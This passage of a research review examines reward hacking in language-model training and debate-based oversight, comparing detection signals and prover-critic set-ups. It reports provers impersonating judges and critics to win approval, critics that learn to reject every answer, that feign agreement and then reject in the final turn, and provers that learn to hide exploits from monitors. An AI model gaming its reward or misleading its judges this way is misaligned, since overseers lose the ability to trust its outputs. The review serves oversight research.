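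The signal also depends on the special reward model. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal vectors did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. However, the special model can monitor a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, as it did in the early-stopping experiment.

### Scores on other tasks

EvalStop, the two-fall rule of Zhang and colleagues, relies on periodic evaluations outside the training reward, such as a benchmark or a comparison with another model's responses. Developers still need trusted answers, but for other tasks. For example, a developer who trains a prover to write research reports might test it on mathematics problems with an answer key. This test can reveal that the reports are getting worse only if the prover also gets worse at mathematics. An exploit that works only on research reports could leave the mathematics score unchanged.

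Other tests can sometimes reveal a decline that the main evaluation misses, as HealthBench did in the weak-verifier medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues. But HealthBench is also a medical test, so this result gives little reason to trust tests on unrelated tasks to do the same.

The rule's error rates come from simulated workloads and training curves. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the declining runs peaked 55% to 75% of the way through training and then lost between 0.10 and 0.30 points of evaluation score. The rule's 99.3% detection rate depends heavily on how noisy the evaluations are:

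| Standard deviation of the noise | Declining runs caught | Improving runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The noise was independent from one evaluation to the next. Zhang and colleagues expect that correlated noise, which may be more realistic, would cause more false alarms.

The rule also reacts late by design, because it waits for two consecutive falls. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, this takes 30% of the planned run after the best evaluation. The developer can return to the best saved checkpoint, but can identify it only from the evaluations. If the chosen tasks do not reflect performance on the training task, the developer will return to the wrong checkpoint.

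### Forecasts from earlier runs

A forecast made before training avoids the delay. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems and built a simulator that predicts when exploitation will become dominant. They define this as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the scoring.

For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the prover writes a correct solution, an exploit or something else. It does not represent the model's weights. At each step it draws a batch of responses, calculates each response's reward relative to the others on the same problem, and updates the probabilities. It estimates from real runs how strongly a reward on one problem changes behaviour on the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

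In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups that differed in learning rate, problem order or number of responses per problem. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings of the set-ups was 0.85.

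One set-up makes the average error look slightly better than it should. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because none of its runs reached the onset and all were assigned the final step. Without this set-up, the simulator's error is 12.9%.

The result is also narrower than a general forecast of over-optimisation, because in all eight set-ups the scoring program accepted any solution that passed tests the model had written itself. This is closer to tampering with the scoring than to exploiting a fixed verifier's judgement. A response could also count as an exploit even if its program worked, so the onset need not coincide with a fall in accuracy. If accuracy does fall, much of the drop may come before half of the responses are exploits.

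The method also relies on known answers. Deng and colleagues used complete sets of tests to label the responses, and the simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems. It cannot predict an exploit that nobody has labelled. It may be most useful for comparing training plans when an exploit is known but hard to remove. The researchers used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one large run about 49, so the simulator saves computation if it replaces at least three large runs.

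### Whether a prover could evade the signals

| Signal | What it needs | When it gives a warning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle rule | A valid limit on the angle | Before any possible fall | The limit is too small |
| Share of outliers | A special reward model and the original model's responses | Once unusual responses become common | Exploits resemble the original responses |
| Scores on other tasks | Tasks with trusted scores | After two consecutive falls | Exploits affect only the training task |
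| Simulated onset | Labelled runs on the same problems | Before the run | The prover finds a new exploit |

A prover cannot evade the rule if the angle limit is valid, because the theorem covers every true reward within that limit. The other three signals have no such guarantee, but the training algorithm does not reward the prover for avoiding a signal that is used only to end a run.

Developers can still select for evasion by accident if they discard every run that triggers an alarm and try again until one does not. Suppose five runs all degrade and each has a 30% chance of escaping detection, as at the highest noise level in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. There is then an 83% chance that at least one escapes detection and the developer keeps a degraded run.

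The risk is greater if the signal becomes part of the reward. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a prover penalised for detected exploits can learn to hide them. Subtracting the outlier distance from the reward, for instance, would favour exploits that resemble ordinary responses. A low share of outliers after such training would be weak evidence of success, because the training would have reduced the same distance that the test measures. A developer who uses one signal as a penalty therefore needs a different one for monitoring.

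### Methods that hold their peak

A late warning does less harm if accuracy stays near its peak. Suppose one method reaches 80% accuracy and then loses three points every 100 steps, while another reaches 75% and stays there. The second method gives a better prover if the developer trains more than about 170 steps past the first method's peak. Saved checkpoints do not solve the problem if the developer cannot tell which one is best.

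Miao and colleagues used their outlier distance in this way, training the policy on

$$r(y) - \gamma\, D(s_y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, $s_y$ is its vector, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, win rates fell markedly late in training. With their reward model and this penalty, they remained stable across the four language models. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the evidence does not come from the distance itself, but it is evidence about preferences rather than correctness.

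Training can also be stable because the policy is prevented from learning much. Miao and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty avoided the late decline but improved less. They also compared the KL and distance penalties on Llama2-7B, using the same special reward model for both. Responses from the policy trained with the distance penalty won on 57.0% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.0%. On harmlessness prompts, they won on 30.0% and lost on 24.2%. The share of outliers still rose late in training when the strength of the distance penalty, $\gamma$, was below 0.1.

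Kenton and colleagues found that adding a critic could hold a prover near its peak accuracy on mathematics problems, which they could confirm because they had the answers. A developer without answers has to assume that the method would be equally stable on a new task, but can first test that assumption on similar tasks with known answers. Choosing a stopping step in advance requires the stronger assumption that accuracy will peak at almost the same step on the new task as on the tasks with known answers.

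## Adding a critic who argues against the prover

When a critic is added, the judge scores the prover's solution only after reading the critic's argument against it. If the prover's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1 - r$. An exploit that would fool the judge without a critic now has to fool it even after the critic has tried to expose it. The developer does not need to know the judge's weaknesses in advance, because the critic is rewarded for any flaw that it can get the judge to recognise.

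Let $J(x, c)$ be the judge's approval of solution $x$ after critique $c$. Against the best possible critic, the prover's reward is

$$\min_c J(x, c)$$

and the best solution is the one for which this minimum is highest. In the game of Irving and colleagues, this is a debate of length two: the prover wins if some solution exists that the judge accepts whatever the critic says.

A critic helps only if its critiques lower the scores of exploits more than those of correct solutions. In the earlier example of optimisation pressure, correct solutions scored 0.8, an exploit scored 1.0, and the exploit became the more common of the two at a pressure of about 32. If critiques lower these scores to 0.7 and 0.3, correct solutions score higher, so more pressure makes the exploit rarer. But if critiques lower the scores to 0.65 and 0.9, the exploit's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.25, and it becomes more common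 than correct solutions at a pressure of about 26.

For this to happen, three premises have to hold:

1. Flaws are easier to show than to hide, so that a wrong solution is open to some critique more damaging than any critique of a correct one.
2. The critic is able enough to find that critique.
3. The judge can follow the exchange well enough to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues largely guaranteed all three premises. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the dishonest player had to name its false answer at the start. The players searched for good moves with full access to the classifier, and the pixels they revealed were always genuine. A written critique can be false,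 so the result provides little evidence about whether the first and third premises hold when models argue in words.

### Training a prover and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Half were used for training and half for validation. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both prover and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. When the judge tried to solve the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The prover started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

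Both players could reason privately before writing the text the judge saw. The prover's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour. Only a separate comparison run used the known answers to set the reward.

For each training problem in a debate run, the algorithm randomly picked one turn, either the solution or the critique. It kept any earlier text fixed, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and updated the model only on those versions. About half of each batch therefore trained the model to solve problems and half to criticise solutions.

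After training, a developer would keep only the prover's first answer and discard the critic. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. On this view, a misleading critique does no harm as long as the pressure it creates leads to correct solutions.

### A prover that wrote its own reviews

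Without a critic, the prover learned to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary, and almost all did by the 60% point. It also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's visible evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

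In one late example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, in that order, at various times of the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The prover treated letter 9 as always coming first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters left from 1 to 7 and answered 2⁷ = 128.

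But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can be absent or can take any of $k + 1$ places in the order. The total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k + 2) = 704$$

The prover's solution then described a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found every step easy to follow. It ended with several unfinished remarks about being rewarded. The real judge repeated the false assumption and accepted 128.

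Late in the debate runs, the prover did not show the same behaviour, probably because an invented concession does little to help it when a real critic speaks next and objects. The prover still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

A critique from one of the debate runs shows how pointing out a flaw can be easier than solving the problem. The prover had to minimise a product, and its answer of about 15.86 relied on a boundary value that the variables can never reach. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic identified the unreachable value within its 100-word limit. The judge checked this by algebra and rejected the answer without finding the correct minimum itself.

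### Peak accuracy and the gap recovered

Kenton and colleagues compared the best validation accuracy under each kind of reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
| Judge after a critique | 0.7474 |
| Known answers | 0.7730 |

Training on known answers serves as an approximate upper limit. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

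The curves differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (judge MCC) declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and judge MCC remained stable for much longer.

A steady win rate could mean that training has settled or that both players are improving at the same pace. To check, the researchers matched provers and critics from neighbouring checkpoints. Later provers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of training, and later critics did better against a fixed prover until about 25%. After that, neither player improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies.

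### Weakening the judge and adding a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the judge's own ability mattered by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem on its own. They compared the judge alone, a debate with one critique, and a debate in which the prover also answered the critique. The prover received the same reward for its rebuttal as for its solution.

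The weakened judge lost accuracy fastest on its own and slowest in the debate with a rebuttal. The prover's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the prover was almost as accurate as it had been against the normal judge with a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had brought no advantage.

The weakened judge started with a lower MCC, but with a rebuttal its MCC fell about as fast as the normal judge's with one critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline matters more for maintaining accuracy than the starting MCC. That would make sense if the prover can learn from noisy verdicts as long as it does not keep making them worse. A low starting MCC still slowed learning.

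Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, and the prover's rebuttals used bold type, capitals and accusations, so the benefit did not come from a more honest exchange. The researchers were more encouraged by the prover's first answers than by anything either player wrote afterwards.

### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the prover to give a wrong final answer and make it convincing. At first it obeyed, but it often jumped to answers that its own working did not support, and in one case it wrote that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training on the judge's approval then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

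With and without a critic, accuracy eventually peaked near the level reached with the normal prompt. Debate again had the higher peak and the more stable judge. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Peak accuracy was about the same as in the debate with normal prompts, but the judge performed worse.

Their explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. The prover also abandoned the instruction when it faced the judge alone, so this recovery is mostly an effect of the reward, not of debate. They acknowledge that the test is mild. A sentence in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a habit of deception learned in earlier training.

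### Alternatives that failed, and the word limit

Two simpler methods did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one. This judge's preference depended on more than correctness, so the prover exploited it faster, even though a correct solution might have exposed the errors in a wrong one. In the other, the prover had to write short numbered steps for the judge to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

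Some versions of debate failed too. Preliminary runs that allowed draws or used frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. In other runs, which set no limit on the length of critiques, the critiques grew much longer and the judge favoured length. The critic soon won on almost every problem, and the prover's accuracy collapsed.

The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess. The limit did not apply to private reasoning or to the prover's solution. It offset the critic's advantage in speaking second, because the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the prover has to write a solution that will withstand an attack it has not seen. Accuracy and training behaviour were similar at all three limits.

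The improvement therefore depended on the critic's word limit. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. However, the critic may need more than 150 words to explain some subtle errors. Even without known answers, developers could have detected the collapse in these runs, because the rewards showed the critic winning almost every debate. A milder imbalance would be harder to notice.

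### Searching a tree of solutions and critiques

Training both players is expensive, and it makes their effects hard to separate. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, selected among samples instead of training the players. For each problem, they drew 50 solutions from a model, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, this came to more than 52,000 pieces of text per problem and cost about $500. The judge read each complete exchange and was asked whether the solution was correct. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no".

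The method evaluates this tree from the inside out. For each solution, it first works out which critique a critic would choose if it drew $m$ of them at random and kept the most damaging. The solution's score is the judge's expected approval after that choice. The method then works out which solution a prover would submit if it drew $n$ of them and kept the one with the highest score. In a pool of $N$ solutions, the one ranked $k$-th from the bottom has probability

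$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

of being chosen. The researchers can thus vary the pressure on each player separately, using the same samples.

Suppose that the pool for the problem about ages has one solution ending in 45 and one ending in 75. Each has two critiques, one vague and one sharp, and the judge gives these invented scores:

| Solution | No critique | Vague critique | Sharp critique | Random critique | Best of two critiques |
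|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| 75 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.325 |

The prover draws two solutions, each equally likely to give either answer, and submits the one that scores higher. It therefore submits the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. Without a critic, the wrong answer, 75, scores higher, so accuracy is 25%. With a random critique, the correct answer, 45, scores higher, and accuracy rises to 75%. Choosing the better of two critiques lowers the wrong answer's score much further, but accuracy stays at 75% because the correct answer already scored higher.

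The real results followed a similar pattern. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the text and a smaller open model judged it. The 28 problems came from competitive programming, visual grid puzzles and theorem proving in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting against the judge alone raised approval and lowered accuracy, which is over-optimisation without any training. The same selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critique lowered approval and raised accuracy on the programming and Lean problems, which reduced the exploitation. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks.

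Results varied around the average. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection of critiques did help, mostly because it found critiques with a numerical counterexample. In one case, the prover had guessed a formula for the expected length of a random walk from a single sample answer. In a weak critique, the critic tried several inputs and found no contradiction, and the judge's approval stayed at 0.59. In a strong one, the critic claimed that the correct answer for one small input was 4, while the formula gave 6, and approval dropped to zero. The correct answer for that input is 5, so the formula does fail there, and the judge was right to reject it but did so on the basis of a wrong calculation.

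A rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while raising approval. This may be because a Lean proof can fail when it gets a lemma's name slightly wrong, and a judge without access to the library cannot tell from the arguments whether the name is right. The judge may then give more weight to the players' confidence than to their evidence. On Lean, letting the prover think for longer also helped more than debate did, while on the other tasks debate helped more. Arcadia Alignment attributes this difference to Lean's need for long chains of reasoning.

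### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined how capable the critic has to be, without training any models. A stronger model wrote solutions, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with each one, and a weaker model judged whether each was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores low.

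*When does debate help a weak judge?* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, and later added mathematics. The scores below are for a judge that sees only the solution, one that also reads a single critique, and one that reads a full debate with rebuttals.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solution only | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
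| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

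Elasky and colleagues report gains in five of the eight cases, but their baseline judge also reads the prover's extended defence of its solution, which often makes the judge too ready to agree. Compared with a judge that sees only the solution, as is usual in training, adding one critique gives a clear gain in the first four rows. Rebuttals change the score by less than two points in seven of the eight rows and lower it by five in the last.

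In the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic could tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. With gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairings, so the study cannot show which matters more. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, since this was true of the model in every pair.

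Where debate succeeded, mistaken approvals fell by 7 to 10 points while mistaken rejections stayed roughly the same. This is useful for training because a mistaken approval teaches the prover to repeat an error.

Even successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic's verdict. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The problems the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain part of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges often just copied the critic. Copying works in their experiment because the critic can agree with the prover. A critic whose reward is $1 - r$ has no reason to agree, and a judge that copied it would reject every solution. So even if a trained critic is better than the judge, the judge still has to recognise when the critic's objections are unfounded.

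### Whether the critic must be trained

Kenton and colleagues conclude from their failed runs with frozen critics that the critic has to be trained together with the prover, but Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was enough on most problems. These results may be compatible if the critics differed in ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was probably much better at finding errors than a small judge that had to answer in one word. Kenton and colleagues do not report how well their frozen critics recognised wrong solutions. If those critics were no better than the judge, we would expect little benefit from them, given the findings of Elasky and colleagues.

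The pressure on the prover also differed. By the earlier formula, choosing the best of 20 solutions corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2. It selects from what the model already writes, so the prover cannot learn a new exploit or carry one from problem to problem. In a long training run, a frozen critic and a frozen judge form a fixed source of reward, and the prover has time to discover what both miss. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility, and a few of its accuracy curves were starting to bend downwards even with a critic.

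The null result also does not rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic, because the study used few problems and its estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a handful of critiques. Arcadia Alignment describes the question as unresolved. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critique from the same number added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Developers with a limited budget might therefore gain more from several independent critiques than from one strong one.

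The training evidence is hard to interpret because the prover and critic shared their weights, so practice at finding errors may have made the model better at avoiding them. Freezing the critic removes this practice but also stops the critic from adapting. Training the prover and critic as separate models would show which change matters, but would take twice the memory.

*RLAC* (2025) gives some support to training the critic. It trained a critic to name one likely fault in a text or program, such as a false claim or an input that would break the code. An external checker then tested for that fault, and the result determined the rewards of both the critic and the prover. Trained critics were more effective than fixed ones. On eight-sentence biographies, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim and needed 5.7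 times as many checks. But the checker rejected false accusations, so this critic could not gain reward by misleading a judge.

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), trained both debaters to argue about reading-comprehension questions. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training. But judges were about as accurate as in the debates when two advocates argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Judges seem to have benefited from hearing a case for each side, and little from the refutation.

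### How much two points and a plateau support

The difference in peak accuracy is probably real but less certain than the reported probability suggests. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats all answers as independent, although answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If the true standard errors were twice as large, the probability would be about 93%. The calculation also combines three baseline runs and four debate runs, which also differed in word limit and prompt.

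The 45% is even less precise, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the upper limit comes from a single run. The share recovered would be 66% if that run's accuracy were at the lower end of its interval, 0.7585, and 23% if debate's accuracy were at the lower end of its own interval, 0.7369.

The two points understate the practical benefit in one respect, because a developer without known answers could not reliably stop training the baseline at its peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the plateau more important than the higher peak.

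Slower training could also explain the plateau. To keep training with two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the prover's solutions. The prover therefore changed less per step, which by itself could postpone exploitation. Slower training would not easily explain the higher peak or the near disappearance of impersonation, so the critic probably did contribute. But the researchers report no single-player run at the same reduced rate, so it is unclear how much of the plateau's length is due to debate, or whether accuracy would eventually fall.

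Mathematics also suits debate in some ways, because a critic can point to a line and the judge can often check it. Critics and judges may find it harder to agree on what counts as a flaw in a research proposal or a summary, so persuasive language could have more influence there. But the task was harder than necessary in another way, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was sound. Finding a faulty step did not show whether the answer was wrong, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

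The judge and the prover also came from the same family of models. This resembles a developer using last year's model to train the next one, which is the situation Kenton and colleagues expect. It is less like a person supervising a far more capable system whose arguments they may be unable to check at all.

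## When the critic misleads the judge

A critic whose reward is $1 - r$ is also a prover with an approval-only reward. Its output is the critique, the judge is its verifier, and its reward does not depend on whether the critique is true. The argument for expecting over-optimisation therefore applies to the critic too. If the judge believes some false objections, training will favour them once making them is an easier way to win than finding real flaws.

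As the prover improves, the critic starts misleading the judge sooner. A wrong solution gives the critic a real flaw to find, but against a correct and well-reasoned one, the critic can win only by misleading the judge into a false rejection. When the prover solves half of the problems, about half of the critic's practice is against solutions it can beat only this way, and that share rises to about 90% when the prover solves 90%.

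A critic may be unable to demonstrate the flaw in a wrong solution. On one programming problem in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, even the strongest critic found no working counterexample, and selecting the most damaging critiques lowered the prover's accuracy.

### Harsh critiques and feigned agreement

In 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, reported false rejection in their training runs. The prover and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In other runs, the judge was the same Qwen model. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

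In the two-turn format, the prover wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn format added a rebuttal from the prover and a final statement from the critic. For comparison, the researchers trained one prover on the judge's approval without a critic and another on known answers. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems and cost about $2.50 in the four-turn format.

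With the weak judge, training with either debate format produced a more accurate prover than training with the judge alone, but a less accurate one than training with known answers. With the stronger judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge classified nearly all solutions correctly from the start.

The judge's verdicts got worse even as the prover improved. In the four-turn run with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

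The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, for example by repeating that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the four-turn format, it also learned to pretend to agree. It first wrote that the solution appeared correct, which gave the prover nothing to rebut, and then declared it "INCORRECT" in the last turn, when the prover could no longer reply.

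The researchers attribute this to the critic always gaining from a rejection and always speaking last. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. Their accuracy comparison is weak evidence for debate, because it used a single random seed and they put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge alone. The evidence for false rejection is better, because false rejections appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic caused them.

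### Learning from a judge that rejects most answers

A prover can keep improving against such a judge because training depends on how its solutions compare with one another. The MATS researchers computed each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of all the prover's attempts at the same problem. A critic that lowers approval for every solution also lowers that average. Arcadia Alignment similarly says that the judge doesn't have to become more accurate, as long as its scores remain informative on average.

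Suppose a prover writes eight solutions to a problem, five correct and three wrong. The acceptance rates below are invented, and the reward is the acceptance rate.

| | Early | Late, ranking intact | Late, tied | Late, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct solutions | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Acceptance of wrong solutions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Share of right verdicts | 86% | 48% | 38% | 37% |
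| Judge MCC | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of a correct solution | +0.26 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of a wrong solution | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0 | +0.03 |

In the second column, the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and is right less than half the time. Training still favours correct solutions, but less strongly than in the first column. If the algorithm also divided by the standard deviation, as in the formula given earlier, the advantages would be the same size in both columns.

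Real verdicts are noisier than these averages. If the judge gave each solution a single yes or no, it would reject all eight in about 28% of such groups, and the prover would learn nothing from them. At the early rates, fewer than 1% of groups would end in a tie.

The ranking disappears if the critic wins almost every time, as it did in the DeepMind runs without a word limit, where the prover's accuracy collapsed. It reverses if critiques do more damage to correct solutions than to wrong ones, which could happen if correct solutions were longer and gave the critic more lines to attack. The share of right verdicts is almost the same in the last two columns, so a developer would need the sign of judge MCC to distinguish a ranking that had disappeared from one that had reversed.

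A positive MCC is still not enough to protect the prover. Suppose one of the three wrong solutions in the second column is an exploit that the judge accepts 30% of the time. Wrong solutions would still do worse than correct ones on average, but the exploit would have the largest advantage in the group.

### Changing the rules of the debate

The MATS runs limited each turn to 768 tokens, enough for several hundred words, while the successful DeepMind runs set limits of 150 words or fewer for critiques. A tight limit prevents the critic from overwhelming the judge with objections, but the critic can still give a harsh verdict in a single word.

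Length may matter for human judges too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with debaters, canvassers and other persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they could deliver more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The study tested persuasion in conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about critiques of solutions.

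The MATS researchers suggest that both players could write their final statements without seeing each other's. The critic could then no longer save its attack for a moment when the prover cannot respond. However, each player could still make a new false claim in its final statement, which the other could not answer. A rule against new claims would help only if the judge could recognise which claims were new.

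**Penalties for spurious critiques.** They also suggest a large penalty for the critic if the prover shows that a critique is spurious. Without an external checker, the judge has to decide whether the prover has shown this, and it may be wrong. Suppose a win is worth 1, and a critique of a real flaw wins 60% of the time, but the prover gets the judge to call it spurious 20% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the critique scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average. With a penalty of 4, it scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the critic would do better with a vague remark that wins 10% of the time and is never penalised.

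A rebuttal lets the prover answer a false objection, and rebuttals helped a weakened judge in the DeepMind study. But the prover spoke last in that study, whereas the critic spoke last in the four-turn MATS runs. A prover that speaks last also has the last chance to mislead the judge, which may be why rebuttals lowered accuracy in Arcadia Alignment's Lean experiments. Longer exchanges also take more compute, and in Arcadia's method the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of turns.

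Developers could give the critic a neutral reward, based on whether it assesses the solution correctly, instead of one that favours rejection. This is simple when the correct answers are known. When they are not, developers could reward the critic for matching the judge's verdict, but it could then earn reward by endorsing whatever the judge already tends to believe. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree, but they did not train it, so their results do not show how it would behave under such a reward. Removing the contest may also be insufficient, since *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026) reports "debate hacking" both when models compete and when they seek consensus.

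### Flaws that nobody can locate

An honest critic can also lose. In recursive debate, the prover divides a claim into subclaims, the critic picks one to challenge, and the prover divides that one further, until the judge can check what remains. The judge sees only a small part of the argument, so the critic has to lead it to the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people, described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest prover makes this impossible.

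Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with prime numbers. Let $x$ be the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test can show both players that $x$ is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. The prover still claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of $x$. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. If it has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly in each round, its chance of guessing correctly in all six rounds of a six-round debate is one in a million.

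The judge could respond by rejecting every argument in which the critic suspects a flaw but cannot find it. That would defeat the dishonest prover, but the judge would also reject long honest arguments whenever a critic claimed to suspect a flaw. It is difficult to tell these honest arguments from dishonest ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the critic with an estimator, which states probabilities instead of locating the flaw. A debate proceeds as follows:

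1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover divides the current claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the next current claim, and a new round begins at step 2.
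6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In simplified form, the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$w_k\, s_k\, (m_k - p_k)$$

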